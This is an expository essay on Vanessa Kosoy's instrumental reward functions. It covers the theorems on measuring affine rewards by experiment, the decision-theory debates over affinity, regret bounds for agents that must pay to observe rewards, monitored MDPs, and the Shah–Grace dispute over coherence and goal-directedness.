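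Going from an experiment to a function is the easier direction. By Proposition 4, starting in a mixture of two states gives the same mixture of the two distributions over histories. An expected score is an average over histories, so it is also the same mixture of the two states' expected scores, and the function is therefore affine.

To prove continuity, Kosoy splits the histories into those of at most $n$ steps and those that are longer. The probabilities of the short histories depend only on the first $n$ steps, so they are nearly the same for two states that nearly agree on those steps. The total probability of the long histories shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, at a rate that holds for all environments at once. Otherwise, for every $n$ there would be an environment in which the experiment had at least, say, a 1% chance of lasting more than $n$ steps. Because the space $IS_\omega$ is compact,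 some sequence of these environments would converge to a limit in the space. In that limiting environment, the experiment would have at least a 1% chance of never stopping, which contradicts the requirement that it stop in every environment.

In the other direction, Kosoy builds an experiment for a given function. If the function depends on only $n$ steps, the construction extends the 5-to-3 trick. For each possible first action, the agent calculates how much what follows could change the reward, then chooses an action with probability proportional to that amount. After the first observation, the score still to be determined is an affine function of an instrumental state with one step fewer, so the agent can repeat the method. The experiment ends after $n$ steps, and all of its scores lie between 0 and 1.

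When $R$ depends on the infinite future, compactness again implies that the first $n$ steps almost completely determine the reward if $n$ is large enough. Kosoy therefore approximates $R$ by affine functions of finite instrumental states. The rewards assigned to the corners of the finite space must be consistent with an affine function. On the square, for example, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ must have the same average reward as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, since both pairs have the same midpoint. Picking a continuation for each corner and using its reward may not meet this requirement. Kosoy proves that a small adjustment always makes the corners consistent, and that the total error is at most one and a half times the amount the first $n$ steps leave undetermined.

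The reward is then a first approximation plus an infinite list of corrections, and Kosoy chooses the approximations so that the sizes of the corrections add up to less than 1. Each of these terms has its own finite experiment. The agent picks one experiment at random, with larger corrections more likely to be picked. It runs that experiment and scales up the score to make up for the ones it didn't run. The scaling factor is less than 2, which gives the range from −2 to 2. Kosoy notes that this range is not the smallest possible.

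The experiment always stops, but Theorem 1 does not bound its average length. That length matters when measurements use up an agent's resources.

### Measuring a state by disturbing it

An experiment estimates the reward of the state in which it began, and that state may no longer exist when the experiment ends. Kosoy illustrates this with a paperclip maximizer named Clippy and a closed box. Levers on the outside control manipulators inside, which can bend scrap metal into paperclips. Mice run around inside and wreck things. Pulling the levers produces sounds that hint at what is happening, but not enough for Clippy to be sure.

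The box also has a window with a shutter. When Clippy opens the shutter, it sees the metal's current shape, but it loses control of the manipulators, which start to move chaotically and ruin whatever they had made. To make paperclips and keep them, Clippy has to leave the shutter closed most of the time.

In the experiment that defines Clippy's reward, Clippy opens the shutter, records what it sees and stops. The score might be 1 if there is an intact paperclip and 0 if not. This score is the reward of the state just before the shutter opened, so a good score is evidence that Clippy was earning a reward, which it ended by opening the shutter. On every other step, Clippy earns the reward without looking. That reward is the score the experiment would have given on average if Clippy had run it then, and it is a fact about the box whether or not Clippy ever runs the experiment.

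Clippy can still learn from the few times it looks. If a certain sequence of levers usually leaves a paperclip behind the shutter, Clippy can use that sequence again later and leave the shutter closed. The agent in Kosoy's Example 1 could not learn this way.

### The case for affine rewards

An agent cannot tell a mixed instrumental state from a lottery over the states in the mixture. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM), a rational agent values a lottery at the average value of its prizes. Kosoy therefore requires the reward function to be affine, meaning that it gives a mixed state the average value of the states in the mixture. Otherwise the reward would depend on features of the agent's model that no observation could reveal.

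The product $xy$ is a simple example of a reward that breaks this rule. We can compare three models of a robot at the center of the square, assuming that nothing after its next move carries further information. In the first, there is a single hidden state with $x=y=0.5$, so the reward is 0.25. In the second, a coin toss has already put the robot at $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$, so the expected reward is 0.5. In the third, the coin toss was between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the expected reward is 0. The expected rewards differ even though all three models make the same predictions about everything the robot could observe.

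Since Kosoy has proved that the mixture and the lottery are indistinguishable, any doubts must concern the VNM theorem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out its four axioms. Preferences must cover every pair of lotteries (completeness) and must not be circular (transitivity). If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity). The fourth axiom, independence, is the most controversial. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted.

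Many people violate independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a famous pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people would rather have a 10% chance of \$5 million than an 11% chance of \$1 million. Most would also rather have \$1 million for certain than a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ are the values of the three amounts, the preference for the 10% chance requires

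$$0.10\,u_5+0.01\,u_0>0.11\,u_1,$$

and the preference for the certain million requires the reverse. No assignment of values fits both.

Some philosophers think these people are rational. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, an agent may give extra weight to worse outcomes. A gamble between a worse prize and a better one is worth the worse prize plus a fraction $r(p)$ of the difference, where $p$ is the chance of the better prize. A cautious agent might use $r(p)=p^2$, which gives an even chance of the better prize a weight of only 1/4.

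This rule can give the same instrumental state two different values. With the reward $0.2+0.5x+0.3y$, the corners $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have rewards 0.2 and 1, so the cautious agent values an even lottery over them at $0.2+0.25\times0.8=0.40$. The corners $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have rewards 0.7 and 0.5, so it values an even lottery over those at $0.5+0.25\times0.2=0.55$. Both lotteries correspond to the center of the square, so the agent's value for that state depends on which of two indistinguishable lotteries it faces.

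Stefansson and Bradley (2015), in *How valuable are chances?*, reject the averaging rule for a different reason. They argue that people may reasonably care about chances themselves, even once they know how things turned out, so a 50% chance of a prize need not be worth half as much as the prize. Someone with this attitude may think a coin still in the air differs from a coin that has landed out of sight. The two are the same instrumental state if no experiment available to the agent can distinguish them.

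Defenders of the VNM axioms reply that agents who break them may make plans they later refuse to carry out, or may turn down free information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these as worries rather than settled refutations. Others keep expected utility and change the description of the prizes. On this view, winning nothing after passing up a certain million is worse than simply winning nothing, because it comes with regret. The Allais choices are then consistent, but the value of a prize depends on what the person gave up to get it.

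These disputes weaken Kosoy's definition less than they might seem to. A reinforcement learner already maximizes its expected total reward, so it averages over hidden states before the question of affinity comes up. People's goals may not fit this form, but that concern applies to nearly all of reinforcement learning. Theorem 1 also gives a way to reach affinity without the VNM axioms, because the expected score of any experiment is affine, whatever one thinks about risk.

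The word "expected" matters here, though. Someone with many copies of the same instrumental state could estimate $x$ from some copies and $y$ from others, then multiply the results to estimate $xy$. But an experiment in Kosoy's sense starts from one copy and reports an average score, and no such experiment has $xy$ as its result. Kosoy's standard for a measurable reward is therefore stricter than the requirement that different rewards correspond to observable differences.

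### Rewards for being certain

Affinity also rules out rewarding an agent for how much it knows. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010), study problems in which the goal is to reduce uncertainty, such as keeping track of a hidden object. An agent can succeed at this without ever seeing the object, for instance by searching every location but one. An ordinary POMDP reward depends only on the current state and action, so it can't express this goal. Araya-López and colleagues instead let the reward be any function of the agent's belief $b$. One of their examples is

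$$\rho(b)=\log_2|S|+\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. This reward is highest when the agent is certain of the state and falls to zero when it considers all states equally likely.

With this reward, the robot on four squares would get a high reward by pushing against a wall. At first it considers squares 1, 2 and 4 equally likely, so its reward is about 0.4. After moving EAST twice without finding the star, it is fairly sure it is on square 4, so its reward is about 0.9.

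The reward is not affine. A robot gets 2 if it is certain it is on square 2 or certain it is on square 4, but only 1 if it considers the two equally likely. An affine reward would have to give it 2 in that case as well. POMDPs with ordinary rewards have the same limitation, and *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) continues the work on removing it. The paper covers some rewards that encourage an agent to keep uncertainty high.

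Araya-López and colleagues raise the possible objection that acquiring information is always "a means, not an end". A doctor wants to be sure of the diagnosis because the right treatment depends on it, and a designer could simply reward a correct diagnosis. They answer that designers sometimes separate the search for information from its use. Someone who sends a robot to explore an area may not know what it will find, so they can't say in advance what each discovery would be worth.

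### The value of having options

Suppose the robot knows its instrumental state and cares only about seeing the star on its next move. It will choose the better move, so its chance of success is $\max(x,y)$. This is 1 at $(1,0)$, where EAST always works, and at $(0,1)$, where WEST always works. At their midpoint it is one half, because each move works half the time. An affine function equal to 1 at both corners would also be 1 at the midpoint, so $\max(x,y)$ is not affine.

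If the robot commits to a move in advance, its chance of success is just $x$ or $y$, which is affine. It stops being affine when the robot can choose between moves. Similarly, if the rewards along the way are affine, the expected total reward of any fixed policy is an affine function of the agent's starting state. The best achievable value is the maximum of these values over all policies. Araya-López and colleagues describe such value functions as convex, meaning the value of a mixture is never higher than the average of the values it mixes.

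The difference is what the agent would gain from knowing where it is. A robot on square 2 or square 4 has a 0.9 chance of seeing the star on its next move if it knows which square it is on, but only a 0.5 chance if it thinks both are equally likely. Learning its position first would therefore raise its chance by 0.4.

Under Kosoy's definition, the value of having options is not an instrumental reward function unless the same policy is best in every state. The two meanings of "instrumental" therefore differ, because the natural measure of a state's usefulness as a means is the best value the agent can achieve from it. Marklund and colleagues trace faulty reward functions to people's beliefs about how best to reach their goals, and "best" suggests such a maximum. A designer who rewarded an agent for exactly how useful each state was would usually be using a reward that Kosoy's definition excludes.

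Many rewards for means rather than ends still meet the definition, such as the value of a state under one fixed plan, or the number of mosquito nets if it has an upper limit. The limit is necessary because every continuous function on $IS_\omega$ is bounded. Clippy could have a reward that rises with the number of paperclips, as long as it levels off.

### Rewards that also depend on the past

Kosoy calls a reward semi-instrumental if it may also depend on the history so far. It has the form $R(h,\mu)$, where $h$ is the record of past actions and observations and $\mu$ is the current instrumental state, and it must be continuous and affine in $\mu$. By Theorem 1, there is then a separate experiment for each history, with its own policy $\pi_h$ and score $r_h$:

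$$R(h,\mu)=R_{\pi_h r_h}(\mu).$$

An aid program might earn reward for the number of people without malaria in the villages to which it has sent nets. Its records determine which villages count, and blood tests in those villages determine the reward. If the program lost its records, it would no longer know where to test and might never be able to estimate its reward again. An agent with an instrumental reward function doesn't have this problem, because it can run the same experiment whatever has happened before.

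Ordinary rewards based on observations are also semi-instrumental, since they depend on $h$ and ignore $\mu$. So is the reward for unloading in Baisero and Amato's corridor, since the history shows whether the agent is carrying a load. The reward for certainty also meets this broader definition, because an agent with a fixed model can calculate its belief from its history. The regret that some philosophers use to explain the Allais choices could be included in the reward in the same way.

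Kosoy still thinks the narrower class is worth studying as a model of goal-directed behavior, because if rewards can depend on the history, every policy is optimal for some reward function.

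## Learning when the reward has to be measured

By Theorem 1, every instrumental reward function can be measured by some experiment, but running the experiment takes time and may spoil what it measures. An agent therefore has to measure enough to learn what earns reward, while leaving time to earn it. Kosoy's Theorem 2 gives an upper bound on the regret of an algorithm that divides its time between measuring and earning reward.

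### Gold balls and silver balls

Kosoy imagines a robot that must sort balls into bins by weight. Some balls are solid gold and the rest are solid silver. The robot can see the color, size and position of every ball, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier.

Suppose one bin is for heavy balls and the other for light ones, and the reward is the fraction of balls in the right bin. A robot that has put all the gold balls in the heavy bin and all the silver balls in the light one is earning either 1 or 0, but it cannot see which. To find out, it can pick a ball at random, weigh it against a standard weight, and score 1 if the ball came from the right bin and 0 otherwise. The expected score equals the fraction of correctly sorted balls, which is the reward, but measuring it this way takes several moves and leaves a ball out of its bin.

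In Kosoy's Example 1, the agent knew the reward of every state but could not see which state it was in. The sorting robot sees its state and doesn't know the reward. What it sees is a label whose physical meaning depends on the transition probabilities $T$, which include how the balance responds to gold. Each hypothesis about $T$ therefore gives every visible state a reward:

$$R_T(s)=R(s,I_T(s)).$$

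Here $I_T(s)$ is the instrumental state that corresponds to $s$. If the reward also depends directly on the visible state, it is semi-instrumental. A robot that knew $T$ could calculate all its rewards without weighing anything.

### Sampling, acting and measuring

Kosoy's algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw one hypothesis at random from the posterior, which is the agent's current probability distribution over hypotheses.
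2. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis for a random number of steps, between 1 and $2L-1$, so that the average is $L$.
3. Run the experiment that measures the reward.
4. Update the posterior by Bayes' rule and start again.

A robot that starts with even odds between gold and silver might draw the hypothesis that silver is heavier and spend the first episode filling the heavy bin with silver. Then it weighs a ball, finds that gold is heavier, and almost certainly draws the right hypothesis next time.

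Without the third step, this would be close to an older method called posterior sampling, which works well when rewards are visible. Given the record so far, the drawn hypothesis has the same probability distribution as the true one, so the best reward achievable under each is equal on average. The agent's regret during an episode therefore comes from the difference between the reward the hypothesis predicts for the agent's policy and the reward the policy earns. If the difference is large, the hypothesis is wrong about something the agent encounters, and the agent's observations will count against it.

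This correction fails if the reward is unobserved. Every hypothesis the robot can draw specifies which metal is heavier, so a robot that takes the hypothesis as true has no reason to use the balance. It could keep putting silver in the heavy bin forever. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented in 2016) makes the same point about agents that must accept a penalty to see their rewards. An agent that acts as if it already knew the rewards never has a reason to accept the penalty. Posterior sampling therefore can't determine when the agent should accept it, and neither can optimism, which acts on the most favorable estimates that the data allow. Kosoy solves this by having the robot run the experiment on a schedule.

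Random episode lengths keep the schedule from missing part of what the agent does. If every episode lasted ten steps and the robot's policy repeated every five, the robot would always measure at the same point in its cycle. With random lengths, each step of an episode has at least a $1/(2L)$ chance of being the last before an experiment. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) also randomizes when the agent draws a new hypothesis, but in a setting where the agent can see its rewards.

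### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Theorem 2 holds in the limit of a very patient agent, as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. There is a constant $C$, the same for all problems, such that

$$\limsup_{\gamma\to1}\frac{\text{regret}(\gamma)}{\sqrt[3]{(\tau+t_{\text{est}})(D_{MB}+1)(D_{RVO}+1)(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}}\le C.$$

Regret here is Bayesian regret multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which makes it the average shortfall per step. It lies between 0 and 1 because the rewards do.

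The measuring time $t_{\text{est}}$ is the longest average duration of the experiment, over all starting states and environments. It has to be finite, which Theorem 1 does not guarantee. Kosoy's Proposition 5 shows that it is finite for a suitable experiment if the reward's dependence on the future fades exponentially, meaning that predictions beyond step $n$ can change the reward by at most a constant times $\lambda^n$, for some $\lambda$ below 1.

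The bias span $\tau$ is the most total reward an agent can lose by starting in the worst state instead of the best one, under any hypothesis, in the limit as the agent becomes perfectly patient. If the robot needs at most 20 steps to put any jumble of balls in order, $\tau$ is at most about 20. For the paperclip maximizer Clippy, which ruins its work whenever it opens the shutter, $\tau$ includes the reward lost while it makes the paperclips again.

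The other two quantities describe the class of reward functions $R_T$ that the agent considers possible. Kosoy defined both in an earlier post, *dimensional regret without resets*. The first is the Minkowski–Bouligand dimension $D_{MB}$. Approximating every member of the class to within $\epsilon$ takes about $(1/\epsilon)^{D_{MB}}$ functions. A finite class has dimension 0, and a class whose members differ only in one real number typically has dimension 1.

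The Russo–Van Roy–Osband dimension $D_{RVO}$ is the length of the longest list of states in which an agent that nearly knows the rewards of the earlier states could still be wrong about the reward of each next state. It is at most the number of states, and at most $k(k-1)/2$ for a class of $k$ functions. The sorting robot has two hypotheses, so $D_{MB}=0$ and $D_{RVO}=1$. If it had ten materials to sort, each of which could be heavy or light independently of the others, $D_{RVO}$ would be at least 10, because weighing nine gives no information about the tenth.

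The theorem assumes a finite set of states that the agent can see. Kosoy chose this case for simplicity and left POMDPs for later work. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows from the start how to run the experiment, and that $\tau$ is finite. If $\tau$ is finite, no action can lower the reward the agent can achieve in the long run, which rules out traps. For example, the robot must not be able to destroy itself or drop a ball down a drain for good. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves that when mistakes can be irreversible, an agent that can ask for help can still achieve sublinear regret, meaning that its average loss per step shrinks toward zero.

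### Where the cube root comes from

An agent with discount factor $\gamma$ effectively plans over $N=1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. If it measures once every $L$ steps, it runs $N/L$ experiments in that time. Suppose each one costs a single step's reward, so that measuring costs $1/L$ per step. The error in an average of $N/L$ noisy measurements is about $\sqrt{L/N}$, and the agent loses roughly that much per step by acting on it. For $N=1000$, the two losses are:

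| Steps between experiments | Experiments | Lost to measuring | Lost to error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The losses are equal when $1/L=\sqrt{L/N}$, which gives $L=N^{1/3}$ and a loss of $N^{-1/3}$, or $\sqrt[3]{1-\gamma}$. Kosoy's proof balances the same two losses in more detail. An interruption costs up to $\tau+t_{\text{est}}$, because the agent spends time on the experiment and then has to recover from it, and the error grows with the two dimensions. The resulting episode length is

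$$L=\sqrt[3]{\frac{(\tau+t_{\text{est}})^2}{(D_{MB}+1)\,D_{RVO}\,(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}}.$$

The agent should therefore measure less often when experiments are expensive and more often when many different reward functions are possible.

If the reward is visible, the agent measures it at every step, and the error after $N$ steps is about $1/\sqrt N$. *Dimensional regret without resets* proves a bound of this kind, with a square root in place of the cube root. When $1-\gamma=0.001$, the cube root of $(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ is about 0.19 and its square root is about 0.083, ignoring constants. When $1-\gamma$ is one millionth, they are about 0.024 and 0.0037, so having to measure the reward raises the bound by a larger factor for agents with longer horizons.

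These figures can be misleading because the sorting robot also has to learn how its arm and the balls behave, and Theorem 2 doesn't account for how hard that is. Kosoy explains that the full bound has a second term, a square root like the one for visible rewards, which disappears in the limit because it shrinks faster. In practice this term may be the larger of the two, because a realistic model can have exponentially many states. If its coefficient were ten times that of the cube-root term, the cube-root term would be larger only for horizons beyond about 17 million steps.

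The schedule is also wasteful for the robot in the example. One clear reading of the balance would show which metal is heavier, but the algorithm would keep weighing balls at the same rate forever. The schedule makes more sense when the reward depends on quantities that the agent can only estimate more and more closely.

### A fixed price for each reward

In active reinforcement learning, the agent decides at every step whether to observe that step's reward, and each observation subtracts a fixed amount $c$ from its total. The reward counts toward the total whether or not the agent observes it. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial, in which the rewards are patients' outcomes and observing them requires expensive medical tests. Kosoy treats active reinforcement learning as a special case in which the experiment that reveals the reward is instantaneous and always subtracts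 the same amount.

The simplest version is a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, whose average rewards it doesn't know. There are no states, so a choice has no effect on later rounds. If two arms differ by $\Delta$ on average, telling them apart takes about $1/\Delta^2$ observations. In an ordinary bandit, the agent loses only $\Delta$ on average each time it observes the worse arm, for a total of about $1/\Delta$. If it must instead give up a fixed amount of reward $c$ for each observation, however similar the arms are, the total is about $c/\Delta^2$. An agent that never finds out which arm is better may lose $\Delta$ in each of $n$ rounds, or $n\Delta$ in total.

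The worst gap for the agent is the one at which identifying the best arm adds as much regret as not identifying it. In the ordinary bandit, this gap is $\Delta=n^{-1/2}$ and the regret is about $n^{1/2}$. In the paid bandit with $c=1$, the gap is $\Delta=n^{-1/3}$ and the regret is about $n^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, the regret is about 1,000 in the ordinary bandit and 10,000 in the paid one. The paid bandit's regret per round is about $n^{-1/3}$, the same cube root as in Theorem 2.

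Unlike Kosoy's algorithm, the best strategy for a paid bandit makes all its queries at the start. If a query isn't worth making now, it won't be worth making in the next round either, because the agent will have learned nothing new and will have less time to use the answer.

Deciding when to stop querying is hard. With $K$ arms that give rewards of 0 or 1, an exact calculation over $n$ rounds takes on the order of $n^{2K}$ steps, or $10^{48}$ for six arms and 10,000 rounds. A rule that considers only the next query usually stops too early, since one observation rarely changes which arm looks best. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many queries in a row it would take to change which arm looks best. The agent keeps querying while their total cost is below a set multiple of what it expects to lose by settling on an arm now. In tests with query costs of 2 and 50, this rule never quite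 beat the best alternative, but its performance held up better across the two costs.

In problems with states, some rewards aren't worth querying, however small the penalty for a query, because they can't affect any decision. The reward for being in chess's starting position is an example, since every game begins there. Krueger and colleagues tested agents in a corridor that ends in a fork, where only the last two states are worth a query. The methods that did best in the corridor estimated the value of knowing the reward separately for each state. In a plain chain of states, simulation-based methods that used one query limit for all states did better, and when the penalty was high, never querying did remarkably well. Krueger and colleagues call these experiments limited in scope, and they prove no regret bound for their methods.

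### A rate that no algorithm can beat

Partial monitoring allows more general feedback than a reward with a price on it. After each action, the agent receives a signal that may bear on the payoffs only indirectly. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) credits Piccolboni and Schindelhauer with introducing these problems in 2001. The best regret that an agent can guarantee over $n$ rounds depends on what the signals let it compare:

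| Class | Regret, apart from constants and logarithms | How the agent can compare its options |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | It has nothing to learn |
| Easy | $n^{1/2}$ | By taking actions about as good as those it is comparing |
| Hard | $n^{2/3}$ | Only by taking actions that are clearly worse |
| Hopeless | $n$ | It has no way to find out which is best |

*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the proof that every finite game belongs to one of these classes. Ordinary bandits are in the easy class, and paid bandits are in the hard class. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) gives an example of a hopeless game in which two actions produce the same feedback, and Kosoy's Example 1 has the same defect.

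The classification gives a lower limit on regret. Theorem 2 gives only an upper limit for Kosoy's algorithm, which leaves open whether another algorithm could do much better. That is a reasonable doubt, because Kosoy had earlier obtained a cube-root bound for visible rewards and then improved it to a square root with a different technique. But when the agent must give up some reward to measure it, no algorithm can improve on $n^{2/3}$ in the worst case. Kosoy's setting includes such problems, so the cube root probably comes from the problem rather than from a weakness in the proof.

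Partial monitoring usually has no states, so it cannot represent an experiment that knocks over what the agent has built. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) finds the same three regret rates, $n^{1/2}$, $n^{2/3}$ and $n$, for a broader class of games with a linear structure and gives matching upper bounds.

### Rewards that are only sometimes visible

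A household robot may get feedback only when its owner is home or a working sensor is nearby. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this with two linked processes. The environment produces a reward at every step, and a second process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor has its own states, actions and penalties. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, the spill still lowers its total reward, even though the robot doesn't see that reward.

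This setup can represent situations that a fixed penalty for measuring the reward cannot: the robot may have to walk to a sensor or wait for its owner, its request for feedback may fail, and it can learn from experience when feedback is likely. Its actions also have lasting effects, unlike in partial monitoring.

Kosoy's experiments are also more general in their timing. The sorting robot needs several moves to estimate the reward of a state that it has since disturbed, whereas a monitor shows a reward only on the step when the agent earns it, if at all. The robot's rewards also follow from how the world works, so it could learn them by accident, for instance by noticing that a shelf sags under gold. However, Kosoy's agent must know its experiment in advance, while a monitored agent can discover how to get feedback.

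Parisi and colleagues tested several ways of handling a missing reward on a grid of nine squares. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal, −10 for entering a penalty square and −0.2 for each step it was monitored. An agent that counted missing rewards as zero walked across penalty squares unmonitored, then asked for monitoring as it reached the goal. An agent that ignored every step without a visible reward learned to ask for monitoring all the time. One method worked in every version of the task. It kept an average of the rewards the agent had seen for each action on each square, and used that average whenever the reward was missing. They proved that this method finds the best policy if the agent can keep returning to every situation, the monitor never shows a false reward, and every reward is visible at least some of the time.

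The agent still has to act to observe the reward. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), it can collect a small coin or a more distant large one, and it sees what they are worth only after pressing a button. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are worth as much as possible, so it takes the nearer one and never presses the button. Krueger and colleagues had predicted this failure of optimism.

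An agent may never be able to observe some rewards. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest. It can never observe what happens on the left. Kosoy's definition excludes such a reward. The paper allows it but changes the standard of success, so that the agent should do as well as it can on the assumption that every reward it can never observe has the lowest possible value. The agent should therefore take the gold bars, even if the chest is there.

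An agent that assumed the worst about unseen rewards from the beginning would never look for those that are merely hard to see. Their algorithm therefore alternates between two learners, one that seeks out rewards it has not yet observed and another that acts cautiously about those it still hasn't seen. It learned faster than earlier algorithms in more than 48 benchmarks. They also proved the first bound on how much experience such an agent needs, which holds even when some rewards are never visible.

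All these agents treat each situation separately, so they learn nothing about one room from seeing a reward in another. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) replaced the table of averages with a neural network that predicts rewards. Their simulated robot waters eight plants in a room. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, but loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for watering the floor. It sees its rewards only in the left half of the room. The rewards it sees don't establish whether plants on the right should be watered, but it learned to water them too and earned about as much in both halves.

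They then put cacti in the right half, where watering one subtracted 1 point. The robot never saw this penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants. The network had generalized in both cases, but the robot could not tell from its observations that the first generalization was right and the second wrong.

As a remedy, they trained 500 networks on the visible rewards and optimized the robot's policy for the more pessimistic predictions. In the strictest version, the robot repeatedly drew ten networks and improved its policy against the one that predicted the worst result. For this test, the left half contained cacti as well as plants, and the right half also had new kinds of plant. A robot with a single network watered one of the new kinds about four times per episode. The cautious robots watered it about a fifth as often, while watering ordinary plants slightly more. This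 caution depends on the networks disagreeing. If all 500 wrongly predicted that watering a new plant would be rewarded, the robot would still water it.

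## What an agent's behavior shows about its reward

An observer cannot recover an agent's reward function from its behavior alone. Even perfect knowledge of the agent's policy, including what it would do after every possible history, is not enough, because every policy is optimal for some reward.

### A reward for doing whatever one does

For any policy $\pi$, we can define a reward that pays for the action the policy would take and for nothing else:

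$$R_\pi(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\pi(h)=a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a robot alternates between moving LEFT and RIGHT forever, whatever it sees. With a discount factor of 0.9, it earns $1/(1-0.9)=10$ under its own $R_\pi$, and no policy can earn more. The same construction works for a robot that plays chess and for one that walks into walls. The construction needs a small correction if a run can end early. For example, if the policy takes a robot over a ledge on its third step, the robot could lose one reward by refusing to step off and then collect many more. Setting the reward to zero after the first departure from $\pi$ removes that incentive.

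$R_\pi$ depends on the history, so it is semi-instrumental. As Kosoy notes, being optimal for some semi-instrumental reward therefore does not distinguish intelligent from unintelligent behavior.

### What coherence implies

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction against an argument that advanced AI will be goal-directed, meaning it will consistently act to make certain outcomes more likely. The argument starts from coherence results such as the VNM theorem, which suggest that agents do best by their own standards if they assign consistent numerical values to outcomes and maximize the expected value. According to the argument, a very capable AI should therefore maximize expected utility, and it will be dangerous if its goals differ from ours.

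In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) describes Shah's reply before disagreeing with it. Shah argues that every policy maximizes some utility function, so we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximizes expected utility. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't wasted her money if she wanted to visit. Similarly, a twitching robot might want to make exactly the twitches it makes. Plenty of behavior is harmless, so a property that all behavior shares can't be enough to make an AI dangerous. Shah's reply leaves room for other reasons to expect goal-directed AI, such as developers training systems by grading the outcomes they bring about.

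Grace objects that the construction shows only that coherence doesn't rule out any behavior completely, and that coherence could still make some behavior much more likely than others. Grace also argues that coherence constrains an agent's internal preferences and its actions together. Suppose an assistant program agrees to a gym membership at \$5 a week, upgrades to one at \$7 that adds morning classes, and then takes \$1 off for using the gym only in the evening. An observer can always invent a goal that these choices serve, such as agreeing to things. But if the program in fact prefers to keep its owner's money and has weighed that preference inconsistently, it is paying an extra dollar a week for classes its owner can't attend, which gives it a reason to change.

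Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other is arguing over whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we would expect the second to drive off once the argument ends. Grace guesses that agents resolve such conflicts by moving to a nearby, less wasteful version of what they already wanted. A creature that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one particular sequence of trades. If so, pressure toward coherence also pushes agents toward goal-directedness. Grace does not know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans still make the inconsistent Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

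Grace's reply depends on facts about the agent's insides, so it leaves standing Shah's narrower point that actions alone do not reveal a goal.

### Leaving the agent's own actions out of the reward

Another response is to restrict what a reward may depend on. Kosoy's preferred model of goal-directed behavior, the instrumental reward function, depends only on the state of the environment. Being optimal for one of these functions "seems like a stronger condition" than being optimal for a semi-instrumental reward, though Kosoy does not prove that it is.

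Suppose the twitching robot is in a room where a lamp goes on and off at random and nothing the robot does has any effect. The instrumental state may change with the lamp, but it changes in the same way whatever the robot does, so every instrumental reward function gives all policies the same expected reward. This remains true if LEFT and RIGHT point a camera at different parts of the room. The robot's choice then affects what it learns, but an affine reward has the same average whether or not the robot has learned anything. Every policy, including twitching, is therefore optimal in this room.

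Now suppose a device remembers the robot's last two moves. A third action, CHECK, lights a green lamp if those moves differed, and then clears the memory. The chance that CHECK would light the lamp is an instrumental reward function. Once the robot has made two moves, it can earn the full reward at every step only by continuing to alternate. So under Kosoy's restriction, twitching can be a goal if it affects the world in a way that an experiment could detect. If the world contained a long, readable log of the robot's actions, instrumental reward functions could single out many odd policies.

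The restriction also allows a constant reward. A function that assigns 1/2 to every instrumental state is continuous and affine, and every policy is optimal for it in every world. Requiring a policy to be optimal for some instrumental reward function therefore rules out no policies by itself, and we need some further reason to prefer one reward to another.

### Why simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior fails to identify its reward when the observer also doesn't know how rational the agent is. They assume that the observer knows a person's entire policy $\pi$ and wants to explain it with a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is a rule that turns rewards into policies and contains all the person's skills and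 biases. An explanation fits if $p(R)=\pi$.

Behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function, because any reward fits an agent's policy $\pi$ when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. This ambiguity can lead to large regret for a helper. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem showing that, whatever policy the helper follows, its regret is at least half the worst possible for some possible reward.

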